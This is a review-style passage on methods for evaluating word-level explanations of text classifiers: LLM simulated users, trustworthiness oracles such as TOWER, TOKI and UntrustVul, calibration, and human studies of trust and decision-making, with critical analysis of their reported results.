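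For text, a common version trains a second model to predict the decisions of the first. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) scores a type of explanation by how much it improves those predictions:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without them}.$$

It justifies using a model in place of a person partly by citing an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues in which a "student" model learned to imitate a "teacher". Chen and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against this, because results with the student differed significantly from results with people.

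### Language models in the user's place

Large language models can read an explanation in ordinary words without special training. *ConSim* (2025) used them as simulated users to compare explanations on a much larger scale. This approximation could motivate studies with people but not replace them. Using a language model also creates a new problem, because it may already be able to do the classifier's job.

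In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's decisions on new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of them, so a simulated user that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only a task description and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, presumably because the same texts were hard to classify for both.

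Adding LIME's word scores for some example texts helped only a little. The language models were supposed to predict the classifier's answer, but on film reviews they gave the correct label almost every time, whatever information they received. Telling them explicitly to simulate the classifier generally made their scores worse.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" stops a language model from simply solving the task, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing those names. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that gave only the real name of the predicted class. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every other explanation of its type because the simulated user could learn from it what "Class 1" meant.

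These language models had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 models, some of them much stronger, on adaptations of five studies with people. One of those studies comes close to testing trust because it measured whether explanations help people decide when to rely on an AI's advice. Participants classified personal records with no advice, with advice and feature scores, or with advice and similar examples.

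All 14 models ranked these three conditions in an order that correlated positively with the human results, but a random order would do so half the time. Only four matched the human order exactly. In the study's text version, participants classified short biographies. The language models were so accurate without help that advice and explanations could improve their answers only a little. Kenny and colleagues left this version out of their main results and advise extra caution when language models replace people in text classification.

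## Can a program judge trust by comparing the highlighted words with the class?

The simulated user in the LIME experiments recognised bad words from a list that Ribeiro and colleagues had given it. A program without such a list could try comparing the meanings of the words with the class. "Superb" is obviously related to the class "positive" and "Anna" is not, so an explanation dominated by "Anna" looks suspicious even to someone who has never seen the training data.

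In software testing, an "oracle" is a procedure that decides whether a program's output is acceptable. A trustworthiness oracle takes a prediction and its word-level explanation, and labels the prediction trustworthy or untrustworthy. A prediction is trustworthy here if it is correct and rests on plausible reasons, a different definition from the one in Ribeiro's simulation.

### Turning relatedness into a number

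To compare "superb" with "positive", a program needs a measure of how closely two words are related. Word embeddings provide one. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, learned from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

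The cosine similarity of two word embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word, but this example uses two. If "positive" is (4, 3), "superb" is (3, 4) and "Anna" is (−3, 4), the similarity of "superb" to "positive" is 24/25 = 0.96, and the similarity of "Anna" to "positive" is 0.

Embeddings are a rough guide to meaning. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts, so they often get similar embeddings. A program may therefore detect that "dull" is related to opinions but not that it is a poor reason for the label "positive".

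### TOWER, and noise as a stand-in for bad reasons

TOWER, from 2024, was the first program to apply this idea to text classifiers. It uses embeddings to compare the words that LIME highlights with the name of the predicted class. If the words are related closely enough to the name, it labels the prediction trustworthy.

TOWER's settings determine what counts as "closely enough." Its developers lacked a large set of predictions already labeled trustworthy or untrustworthy by people, which they could have used to choose those settings. They instead trained about 1,600 models on data with increasing amounts of deliberately introduced errors, or noise. They assumed that more noise makes a model less trustworthy, and looked for settings under which TOWER's verdicts became less favorable as noise increased. With suitable settings, TOWER did detect the assumed decline.

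Noise is a convenient proxy because the experimenter controls the amount, but it damages a classifier differently than a shortcut does. Random errors weaken the connection between words and labels, so the classifier learns to rely on arbitrary words and makes more mistakes. The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host" had learned from correctly labeled posts that contained a misleading pattern, which random noise can't reproduce.

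TOWER then did badly on 328 explanations that people had judged, of which 293 were trustworthy, 21 were untrustworthy and 14 were neither. Its F1 was 0.56 for the trustworthy explanations and 0.21 for the untrustworthy ones. On the 314 with a clear label, tossing a coin would give about 0.65 and 0.12, and labelling every explanation trustworthy would give 0.97 for the trustworthy ones. TOWER was therefore somewhat better than chance at identifying untrustworthy explanations but worse than chance at identifying trustworthy ones.

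The published analysis describes 60 of the errors as explanations "falsely labelled trustworthy". That cannot be right, since only 21 explanations were untrustworthy, or 35 counting the undecided ones. TOWER must mainly have rejected explanations that people accepted, which also fits the low F1 for trustworthy explanations. Such errors waste a reviewer's time but don't let shortcuts through, as wrongly accepting explanations would.

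### How TOKI finds its keywords

TOKI, a program from 2025, no longer requires every good reason to resemble the class name. It first builds a list of keywords for each class and then checks new explanations against the list:

1. It runs an explainer on a sample of the training texts and pools the words that the explainer highlights for each class.
2. It groups the pooled words into clusters of similar meaning, using six embedding methods together. A distance threshold determines how similar the words in a cluster have to be.
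3. It keeps the clusters that lie near the class name, and their words become the keywords of that class.
4. For a new prediction, it separates the highlighted words that are related to the keywords from those that are not, and compares the total importance of the two groups.

Let $E$ be the set of highlighted words, $s_w$ the score of word $w$, and $R$ the highlighted words that are related to the keywords of the predicted class. TOKI calls the prediction trustworthy if

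$$\sum_{w\in R} s_w \;>\; \sum_{w\in E\setminus R} s_w .$$

If "superb" in the Anna review is related to the keywords for "positive" and "Anna" is not, the related words total 0.15 and the unrelated ones 0.25, so TOKI labels the prediction untrustworthy. That is sensible, since the name contributed more to the label than the praise did. But if LIME had scored "superb" 0.26 on another run, TOKI would have labeled the prediction trustworthy.

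The rule also treats all words unrelated to the class alike. If LIME had highlighted "acting", which is neither praise nor a shortcut, its score would count against the prediction just as the score for "Anna" does.

TOKI depends heavily on its keyword list. Its developers also tested a version that skips the first three steps and compares the highlighted words directly with the class name, much as TOWER does. On posts from the hate speech dataset HateXplain, this version accepted only 1.4% of the predictions it should have accepted, while the full version accepted 96.1%. An insult can be a good reason to label a post hateful even if it doesn't resemble the word "hate". This may also be why TOWER rejected so many good explanations.

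To find the keywords for HateXplain, TOKI had to explain 2,364 training posts. On a laptop, this took about 98 hours with LIME but little more than an hour with word omission. TOKI has to do this only once per classifier. Each new prediction then took about two more minutes with LIME, nearly all of it spent on the explanation.

### Where the right answers came from

To test TOKI, its developers needed predictions already labeled trustworthy or untrustworthy. They collected these from several sources and defined the right answer differently for each. The counts below are for explanations made with LIME.

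| Part of the benchmark | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's user study | 311 | 47 | whether people could guess the classifier's output, and how confident they were |
| CAMS, posts about mental health problems | 1,206 | 739 | overlap with phrases that annotators had marked |
| HateXplain | 3,002 | 304 | overlap with words that annotators had marked |
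| The developers' own set | 226 | 19 | direct judgements by three trained participants |

With a further set called Issues, the whole benchmark has about 8,000 predictions.

For the predictions taken from Nguyen's study, a person's correct and confident guess of the label counted as a sign that the prediction was trustworthy, while a correct but hesitant guess or a wrong but confident one counted as a sign that it was untrustworthy. People can guess a label correctly from the text outside the highlighted words, so these trust labels partly reflect how easy the text was to classify.

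For CAMS and HateXplain, the developers took the ten words that mattered most to the classifier and counted the prediction as trustworthy if annotators had also marked at least half of them. The Anna prediction would pass under this rule, because the annotator marked one of the two highlighted words. TOKI would reject it based on LIME's scores. The two rules were more alike in the actual test, because TOKI weighted all highlighted words equally for these datasets.

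The developers' own set is the closest to the question TOKI is meant to answer. It covers six public classifiers for tasks such as film reviews, news topics and emotions. Three people first guessed the right label for a text, then saw the prediction with LIME's explanation and judged whether the prediction was trustworthy. The developers kept only cases where both the classifier and the participants had the label right. They noticed that participants often rejected a prediction when unrelated words had much higher scores than the rest. TOKI's rule makes the same comparison, so good results on this set partly reflect how well the rule describes these three people's judgments.

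### A rival that accepts everything

TOKI's accuracy with LIME was between 0.878 and 0.958 on the five parts of the benchmark. But few of the predictions were untrustworthy, so a rule that ignores the explanation and always answers "trustworthy" would also have high accuracy. On Nguyen's data, it would be right in 311 of 358 cases, or 0.869.

On Issues, this rule, which ignores its input, scores 0.980 and TOKI scores 0.958, so TOKI made about twice as many mistakes. The table gives the comparison for the other four parts.

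| Part of the benchmark | Accuracy of TOKI | Accuracy of always answering "trustworthy" | G-mean of TOKI | G-mean of the confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's user study | 0.930 | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.533 |
| CAMS | 0.878 | 0.620 | 0.854 | 0.631 |
| HateXplain | 0.933 | 0.908 | 0.797 | 0.624 |
| The developers' own set | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.831 | 0.312 |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a developer uses an oracle to find the rare bad predictions. The geometric mean, or G-mean, gives equal weight to both kinds of prediction:

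$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{specificity}}$$

Sensitivity is the share of trustworthy predictions that the program accepts, and specificity is the share of untrustworthy ones that it rejects. The rule that accepts everything has a specificity of 0, so its G-mean is 0 as well. TOKI's was about 0.8 or higher on all four parts in the table. (The last column is for a rule that trusts a prediction whenever the classifier's confidence is high enough.)

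On the developers' own set of 245 predictions, TOKI and the constant rule were equally accurate, with 19 mistakes each, but their mistakes were different. The constant rule accepted all 19 untrustworthy predictions, while TOKI accepted only five of them and wrongly rejected 14 trustworthy ones. TOKI therefore flagged 28 predictions, half of them correctly. A reviewer could find 14 of the 19 untrustworthy predictions by reading those 28 explanations instead of all 245.

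The published rates imply that TOKI flagged 318 of 3,306 predictions on HateXplain. By the benchmark's standard, 201 of those were untrustworthy, and TOKI missed another 103 untrustworthy predictions. So TOKI is useful for deciding which explanations to read first, but a prediction it doesn't flag may still be untrustworthy.

The figures for the developers' own set are also very uncertain because it has only 19 untrustworthy predictions. A 95% confidence interval for the share of these that TOKI catches runs from about 49% to 91%.

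### Can the classifier's own confidence do the job?

Every classifier already gives a probability for its own prediction, which might indicate whether the prediction can be trusted. Using this probability requires no explainer and no extra computation. TOKI was therefore compared with a rule that trusts a prediction if its confidence is at least 0.9, the threshold that gave this rule the best G-mean.

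Confidence separated trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions hardly better than chance. Depending on the part of the benchmark, 76 to 94% of predictions with confidence above 0.9 were trustworthy, but so were 51 to 91% of those below 0.8. On the developers' own set, the rule caught only two of the 19 untrustworthy predictions and wrongly rejected 17 trustworthy ones.

A classifier's confidence can be justified even when its predictions rest on a bad reason. If 95% of Anna's reviews are positive, a classifier that relies on her name can be well calibrated at 95% confidence. This means that predictions made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Relying on the name becomes a problem only when someone else called Anna posts a review.

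Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this problem in five language models on eight text classification tasks. They measured calibration by sorting predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. With $n$ predictions in total, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big| .$$

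A word counted as a shortcut if it was among the three most influential words in a text and the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. On news topics, all five models had an error of 0.01, yet 92 to 97% of their predictions relied on shortcuts by this definition.

That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition also covers good evidence. Bihani and Rayz give the word "awesome" as one example of a shortcut for positive sentiment. They also admit that words such as "President" and "Minister", which often point to world news in the news data, can be genuine clues.

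They also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but they base this on the ratio of a model's F1 to its shortcut use. A model with a low F1 gets a poor ratio whatever words it uses. In irony detection, RoBERTa had a lower calibration error than a related model, DeBERTa (0.14 against 0.35), but a worse ratio. The two relied on shortcuts about equally often, in 84% and 86% of predictions. RoBERTa's ratio was worse because its F1 was about 0.34, while DeBERTa's was about 0.65. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts. It does illustrate that calibration measures how well confidence matches correctness, not which words led to the answer.

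The clearest example comes from *UntrustVul* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025), which examined programs that classify code as vulnerable or safe and highlight suspicious lines. In one function, the flaw was a line that opened a file without checking where the file's name led. One detector was nearly 100% confident that the function was vulnerable, but gave this line only 8% of the total importance. Another was less confident, at 94%, but gave the line 32%, more than any other line. Across thousands of predictions by four detectors, confidence was only weakly correlated with how well the highlighted lines overlapped the truly vulnerable ones. The rank correlation was 0.11 for one detector and between −0.19 and −0.14 for the others.

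### The verdict depends on the explainer

TOKI checks only whether the highlighted words are plausible. It assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that the classifier used those words. The "explainer" that highlights any word from a dictionary of praise would therefore pass TOKI's check for every positive prediction, including those that rest on "Anna".

The size of this problem is visible in TOKI's own results. Its developers repeated the tests with word omission and with a gradient method, and published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for each. These three numbers determine what share $p$ of the predictions counted as trustworthy, because

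$$\text{accuracy} = p\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\times\text{specificity}.$$

For the gradient method on HateXplain, the accuracy was 0.684, the sensitivity 0.385 and the specificity 0.785. So $p$ = (0.785 − 0.684)/(0.785 − 0.385), or about 0.25. The same calculation for the other cases gives these shares:

| Dataset | LIME | Word omission | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 91% | 87% | 25% |
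| CAMS | 62% | 53% | 82% |

When the developers replaced LIME with gradients but kept the same classifiers, the share of "trustworthy" predictions fell from 91% to 25% on HateXplain and rose on CAMS. These shares cannot all accurately describe how often the classifiers had plausible reasons. On these two datasets, the benchmark's labels depend as much on the explanation as on the prediction.

TOKI itself also did worse with gradients. On HateXplain its accuracy was 0.684, below the 0.75 that always answering "untrustworthy" would give. On CAMS it was 0.539, compared with 0.82 for always answering "trustworthy". The developers recommend LIME, which did best throughout. But a higher score against labels based on plausibility is no evidence that LIME explains these classifiers more faithfully.

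### Bad reasons that are related to the class

A name like "Anna" is an easy case because it has nothing to do with the class, but some shortcut words are related to the class. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) describes how hate speech classifiers can be over-sensitive to words for groups of people, such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black". In one example, a BERT classifier labeled a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa as hate speech.

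Such words are common in discussions of hatred, so an embedding may well place them near the class name. They are also likely to be among TOKI's candidates, which come from the highlights of the classifier under test. A *Reproducibility Report* (2021) on the hate speech study explains that the study's list of 25 identity words came from the words with the most weight in a simple hate speech classifier. TOKI would start from a similar list of influential words and judge them only by their distance from the class name. If "Muslim" passed that test, TOKI would approve every correct prediction of hate speech that relied on it.

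A classifier that reacts to the name of the attacked group and ignores the insult could still do well on the benchmark. Annotators who mark a hateful phrase often include the group's name, and the label for HateXplain depends only on whether enough of the highlighted words fall inside the annotators' marks.

The list of relevant words can instead come from outside the classifier. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) checks whether language models' written explanations mention words known to be predictive for the task, and separates words that support the predicted label from those that contradict it. This separation avoids a problem with embeddings, which tend to confuse opposites. An external list also avoids judging the classifier by its own word associations.

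But a word can be predictive without being a good reason for the label. "Anna" predicts positive reviews in the invented dataset, and Bihani and Rayz define a shortcut partly by its strong statistical association with the label. Someone still has to decide which predictive words are legitimate. In the hate speech study, the researchers decided this themselves when they picked out the identity words. They then trained the classifier to give those words less importance, which greatly reduced false alarms on presumably harmless text.

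### Tuning, and predictions that are simply wrong

TOKI's developers set the distance threshold for the clusters to 0.3 after trying different values on the benchmark. The best value ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 depending on the dataset, and above 0.6 nearly every word became a keyword, so TOKI accepted almost everything. Choosing a setting on the test data makes the results look better than they would on new data. The effect is probably modest, because one value worked reasonably well for several datasets and the confidence rule had the same advantage. A developer with a new classifier has no labeled predictions to check whether 0.3 is suitable.

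A larger gap between the benchmark and real use is that both Nguyen's part and the developers' own set contain only correct predictions. In real use, nobody knows which predictions are correct, and a wrong one is untrustworthy by definition. In the misclassified review of Steve Martin's film, highlights such as "funniest" are clearly related to the class "positive", so TOKI's rule would favour accepting the wrong prediction. At best, TOKI measures whether the highlighted words would be good reasons for the label if the label were right.

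### Comparing with past cases instead of a class name

*UntrustVul* is a successor to TOKI for computer code, by some of the same researchers. The class name "vulnerable" would help little in judging a line of code, so Tung and colleagues compare highlighted lines with lines that caused vulnerabilities in the past. They trained three classifiers on about 26,000 such lines and had them vote on whether a new line could plausibly be vulnerable.

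A harmless-looking line can still matter if it controls what happens at a dangerous one. The program therefore traces how each highlighted line affects the others and counts the steps to the nearest line that looks dangerous. If line $i$ has importance $s_i$ and is $d_i$ steps from a dangerous-looking line with importance $s'_i$, the score of the prediction is

$$T = \sum_i \frac{s_i+s'_i}{1+d_i},$$

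where the sum leaves out lines with no connection to a dangerous one. For a dangerous-looking line itself, $d_i$ and $s'_i$ are both 0. In the function with the unchecked file, the vulnerable line contributes 0.08. A condition one step before it has an importance of 0.06 and contributes (0.06 + 0.08)/2 = 0.07. The total for the nearly certain detector is 0.15, a low score, because most of the importance went to lines that have no effect on the flaw.

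This corrects a weakness of TOKI's rule, which treats each word separately. The equivalent in text would be to recognise that "not" matters because of the "great" that follows it. Grammar could supply such connections, although they are much looser in a film review than in a computer program.

*UntrustVul*'s results need the same adjustment as TOKI's, with the classes reversed. Between 64 and 93% of the detectors' correct alarms were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset. Always answering "untrustworthy" would have been more accurate than *UntrustVul* in six of the eight comparisons. For one detector on the main dataset, *UntrustVul*'s accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.93 for the constant answer. On G-mean, where the constant answer scores 0, *UntrustVul* scored between 0.70 and 0.86, and a rule based on confidence scored between 0.35 and 0.58.

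Tung and colleagues counted a prediction as untrustworthy if the overlap between highlighted and truly vulnerable lines was at most 0.5. Overlap is the number of lines in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They say they used this cut-off because it gave the best results. Choosing the cut-off this way is a more serious kind of tuning than adjusting a program's settings, because the cut-off defines the right answers.

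*UntrustVul* also depends on marked examples, which most text datasets lack. Its historical lines come from records of how programmers fixed known vulnerabilities. These records serve as a large rationale dataset that nobody had to commission, and few other fields have an equivalent. Once trained, the program can judge code whose vulnerable lines nobody has marked, including code from other projects. For a text classifier on a well-covered subject such as film reviews, an evaluator could perhaps use marks from an existing dataset in the same way.

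### Learning the verdict from people

A program can be trained to judge explanations using examples that people have rated, instead of following a written rule. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) introduces REX, a program that withholds a prediction when the explanation for it seems poor. REX receives the importance scores and measurements of how faithful and stable the explanation is. It therefore relies less than TOKI on the assumption that explanations are accurate, though the measurements have all the weaknesses of deletion tests.

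Stradiotti and colleagues tested REX on tables of numerical and personal data, not on text. For five datasets, they simulated human ratings by listing which features should matter and which should not, then checking the explanations against the lists. An explanation counted as good only if it passed this check and was not among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable. They scored REX by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one. REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5.

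They then collected real ratings from participants, who saw a diagram of a shot at goal in a football match, a model's estimate of the chance of scoring, and an explanation based on features such as the distance to the goal. Five people rated each of 1,050 explanations, and the researchers removed those the raters disagreed on most. On the remaining explanations, REX scored 0.64 and the model's confidence scored 0.46, which is slightly worse than guessing.

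The drop to 0.64 resembles TOWER's results, which followed artificial noise well but failed on human judgements. Both programs did best where researchers had used a rule to produce the right answers. The football task also differs from the other five in ways besides its ratings, so part of the drop may have other causes. But REX had been trained on ratings of the same task and still predicted them only moderately well, which suggests that people's judgements of an explanation are hard to reduce to the features the explanation mentions.

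A large language model can take account of context and negation, which might make it a better judge than embeddings or a small trained program, but it may also be easier to mislead. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that assess answers to questions about images. It kept the answers the same and varied only the explanations, and plausible explanations could change the judges' verdicts. The size of the effect varied by judge and dataset. A judge of this kind would be least reliable when an explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

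## Do people's guesses and trust ratings measure the quality of an explanation?

Researchers who test explanations with people usually have participants guess the classifier's output from the highlights, rate their trust or satisfaction, or do a real task with the explanation's help. None of these measures requires a rationale dataset, but each can be high for reasons other than the explanation's quality. A participant who sees "Anna" and "superb" highlighted in the invented review would probably guess "positive" just from reading that the acting is superb. The same participant would probably trust the classifier more if the highlights left out "Anna", although that would hide the shortcut. If the task were to decide whether Anna liked the film, participants could do it without highlights.

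### Guessing the classifier's output

Nguyen asked crowd workers to guess how a small neural network had labelled film reviews and newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. Workers saw a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words, guessed the network's label, and rated their confidence. The instructions included examples of the network's mistakes, so workers knew that its label could differ from the true one. Five workers judged each explanation, for a total of 15,300 judgements. The table shows how often they guessed correctly.

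| Highlighted words | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 62% |
| LIME with 500 copies | 80% | 74% |
| LIME with 5,000 copies | 85% | 76% |
| Word omission | 87% | 74% |
| Gradient method | 85% | 79% |

Every explainer scored higher than random words, but part of each score may come from people reading the text rather than from the highlights. The network had correctly classified 62% of the sampled reviews and 69% of the sampled posts, so someone who ignored the highlights and always gave the true label would have matched its prediction at those same rates. For the posts, that is only 5 to 10 percentage points below the explainers' scores.

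Texts that the network misclassified are a better test, because anyone who guesses the true label for them will be wrong about the network's prediction. With ten random words highlighted in newsgroup posts, workers guessed the prediction correctly for 66% of the posts that the network got right and 51% of those it got wrong. Highlighting words chosen by word omission instead raised accuracy by 7 points on the posts the network got right and 23 points on those it got wrong. Poché and colleagues found that language models acting as simulated users often solve the classification task themselves, so they recommend including extra misclassified texts.

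Nguyen also deliberately damaged some explanations of film reviews. When random words replaced eight of the ten highlighted words, correct guesses fell from 86% to 65%. The deletion score AOPC fell much further, from 0.263 to 0.041. The accuracy of guesses depends on the quality of the highlights, but it can stay fairly high even when an explanation is badly damaged.

For individual explanations, deletion scores were only weakly related to how well workers guessed. On film reviews, the rank correlation between AOPC and the share of workers who guessed correctly ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on which label the network chose and whether it was right. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts, the correlation was −0.16, so workers tended to guess slightly worse when explanations had better deletion scores.

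Two of Nguyen's examples suggest why. The network had learned to associate "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews. When it wrongly labeled a review as positive, word omission highlighted both names, and most workers guessed incorrectly. In the other example, the network assigned an email from the atheism group to Christianity. The highlights included "thank", "mail" and "proofs", which were more common in the Christian group. Deleting a small share of the words changed the prediction, so the explanation had a good deletion score, but workers guessed "atheism", which was clear from the text.

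In both cases the highlights seem to have accurately shown which words the network relied on, and people guessed badly because relying on those words made no sense to them. An explainer that reveals a shortcut can therefore get a lower score for showing a developer what is wrong with the network.

Hiding the text prevents people from guessing the class by reading it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did this in one of three tasks, each designed for a different purpose of an explanation. Participants saw only the three top-ranked words or phrases and guessed the class. A correct answer earned the explainer 1 point if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer lost it the same amount. LIME averaged about 0.70, and random words less than 0.10. LIME still scored 0.64 when the network was confidently wrong.

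This is good evidence that LIME picks words people associate with the predicted class, but weaker evidence that its explanations are faithful. The "explainer" that highlights words from a dictionary of praise would also do well whenever the prediction was "positive". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore use this task to test whether explanations justify a prediction, and a separate task to test whether they show how a classifier behaves.

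### Choosing the better of two classifiers

The best-known human test of LIME asked people to choose the better of two classifiers, where the right answer was known. One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting", and the other was a version trained after many of the misleading words were removed by hand. The original was more accurate on the newsgroup test posts, at 94.0% against 88.6%, so anyone relying on the usual test accuracy would have chosen it. But the cleaned version did better on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism, which lacked the newsgroup clues. It was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the original.

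Crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions side by side for six documents, with up to six words per explanation. They then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Either LIME or greedy removal produced the explanations, and the documents were selected either at random or by submodular pick. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. People were good at choosing the better classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and submodular pick.

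An explainer can't succeed here by making every prediction look sensible, because people need to see a difference between the classifiers. It could still succeed by exaggerating a real difference. All 400 participants judged the same pair of classifiers, and the worse one had an unusually visible fault. The large sample makes the result reliable for this pair, but it doesn't show how often people would spot other faults.

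Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked people to choose the more reasonable of two networks, one well trained and one weaker. For Amazon reviews, the weaker network had gone through the training data only once. For abstracts of scientific papers, it had seen only one narrow topic from each of computer science, mathematics and physics. In both cases, its F1 was 0.09 lower. Participants saw one text that both networks had put in the same class, with the top three words or phrases for each network.

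In a third task, participants saw an uncertain prediction and the evidence for and against it, but not the text. They had to name the true class. The table gives average scores for all three tasks on a scale from −1 to 1, first for Amazon reviews and then for abstracts. Grad-CAM-Text is a gradient method that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni developed for this type of network.

| Explainer | Choosing the better network | Guessing the predicted class | Finding the true class |
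|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |

LIME helped participants guess the predicted class very well but was nearly useless for the other two tasks. On Amazon reviews, no explainer was significantly better than random words at helping participants identify the weaker network, and participants agreed with one another barely more than expected by chance.

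The results probably differ from those of LIME's own study because participants here saw one text instead of six, and because an undertrained network doesn't rely on a single absurd cue like "Posting". Participants' choices also depended on how the explanations were presented, which is unrelated to which network is better. When two explanations made about equal sense, people preferred the one with more phrases, and some said they had penalised phrases that ran across the end of a sentence.

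In the third task, participants mostly accepted the network's prediction. On Amazon reviews, explanations made of random words had an average score of 0.53 when the network was right and −0.43 when it was wrong. LIME's scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and −0.45. Even random words would have seemed helpful if only the correct predictions had been considered.

### Ratings of trust

A trust rating is easiest to interpret when the experimenter knows whether it should rise or fall. LIME's developers deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing explanations for the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

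The fall in trust is convincing because nearly all the students could also name the fault. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The students also had the background to recognise this kind of problem. When a classifier has no known fault, a higher trust rating could reflect clear writing, an attractive layout or a conclusion the participant already agreed with.

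Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, examined ratings of explanations for hate speech classification. Eight participants each judged 100 cases in four versions:

- the label from a BERT classifier, with no explanation
- an explanation written by a GPT language model on its own
- a GPT explanation based on BERT's label
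- a GPT explanation that also used word scores from SHAP

They gave 9,600 ratings of plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, each on a scale from 1 to 5. All three types of written explanation scored higher than the bare label on every question. But trust hardly depended on whether the classification was correct. Average trust when it was wrong was 96 to 98% of the average when it was right.

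The thesis also reports that participants' faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to measured faithfulness, with correlations below 0.03. However, Aziz defined true faithfulness using the words that HateXplain's annotators had marked, and agreement with those marks measures plausibility. The result therefore shows that participants' ratings did not follow the annotators' marks. It doesn't establish whether the ratings followed the classifier's actual reasons. Adding SHAP scores raised the faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points but did not help participants recognise which explanations matched the marks.

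The finding about wrong classifications is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on that definition. But it comes from only eight people, and people often disagree about what counts as hate speech. Aziz suggests that fluent language made the explanations credible. That would fit the higher ratings for GPT's own explanations, which could match BERT's reasons only by coincidence.

### Better decisions, or just more agreement?

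The most direct test of an explanation's usefulness is whether it helps people do their actual job better. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared this test with people's guesses and trust ratings. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's answers about whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

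In one experiment, 183 people guessed what the AI would answer. In the other, 102 people made their own decisions about the meals. Of these, 65 received the AI's advice with explanations, and each of them saw both types.

| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing task: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Guessing task: average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Real decisions: average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
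| Real decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Guessing accuracy did not favor either explanation. People who guessed the AI's answers trusted it more when they saw the similar meals, while people who made real decisions trusted it more when they saw the ingredients, even though the ingredients made them worse at noticing its mistakes. The differences in trust were small but statistically significant, and repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

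Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the reversal. People have to study the explanation to guess the AI's answer, but they can skip it when deciding about a meal. In a follow-up, 11 people thought aloud while making real decisions. Eight preferred the similar meals, as in the guessing task, perhaps because talking made them pay closer attention. This evidence is only suggestive because the group was small and mostly graduate students.

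A better result on the real task can also mislead, because explanations can raise accuracy without improving people's judgement. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, so the explanations could have produced the last gain just by persuading people to follow the advice more often. We need the results for cases where the advice was wrong to tell better judgement from greater obedience.

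The study shows that the three measures can give different results and that people can put more trust in the less helpful explanation. But it used pictures and an invented AI, which had no real decision process for the explanations to match, so it can't show which measure would best identify a faithful highlight.

The LIME paper also includes a real text task, in which crowd workers looked at explanations of the faulty newsgroup classifier and marked words it should stop using. Ten people each produced a cleaned classifier, five others then worked on each of those, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and made the classifier much more accurate on the web pages. With submodular pick, people removed about 200 words in total, 174 of which were each chosen by at least half of the participants.

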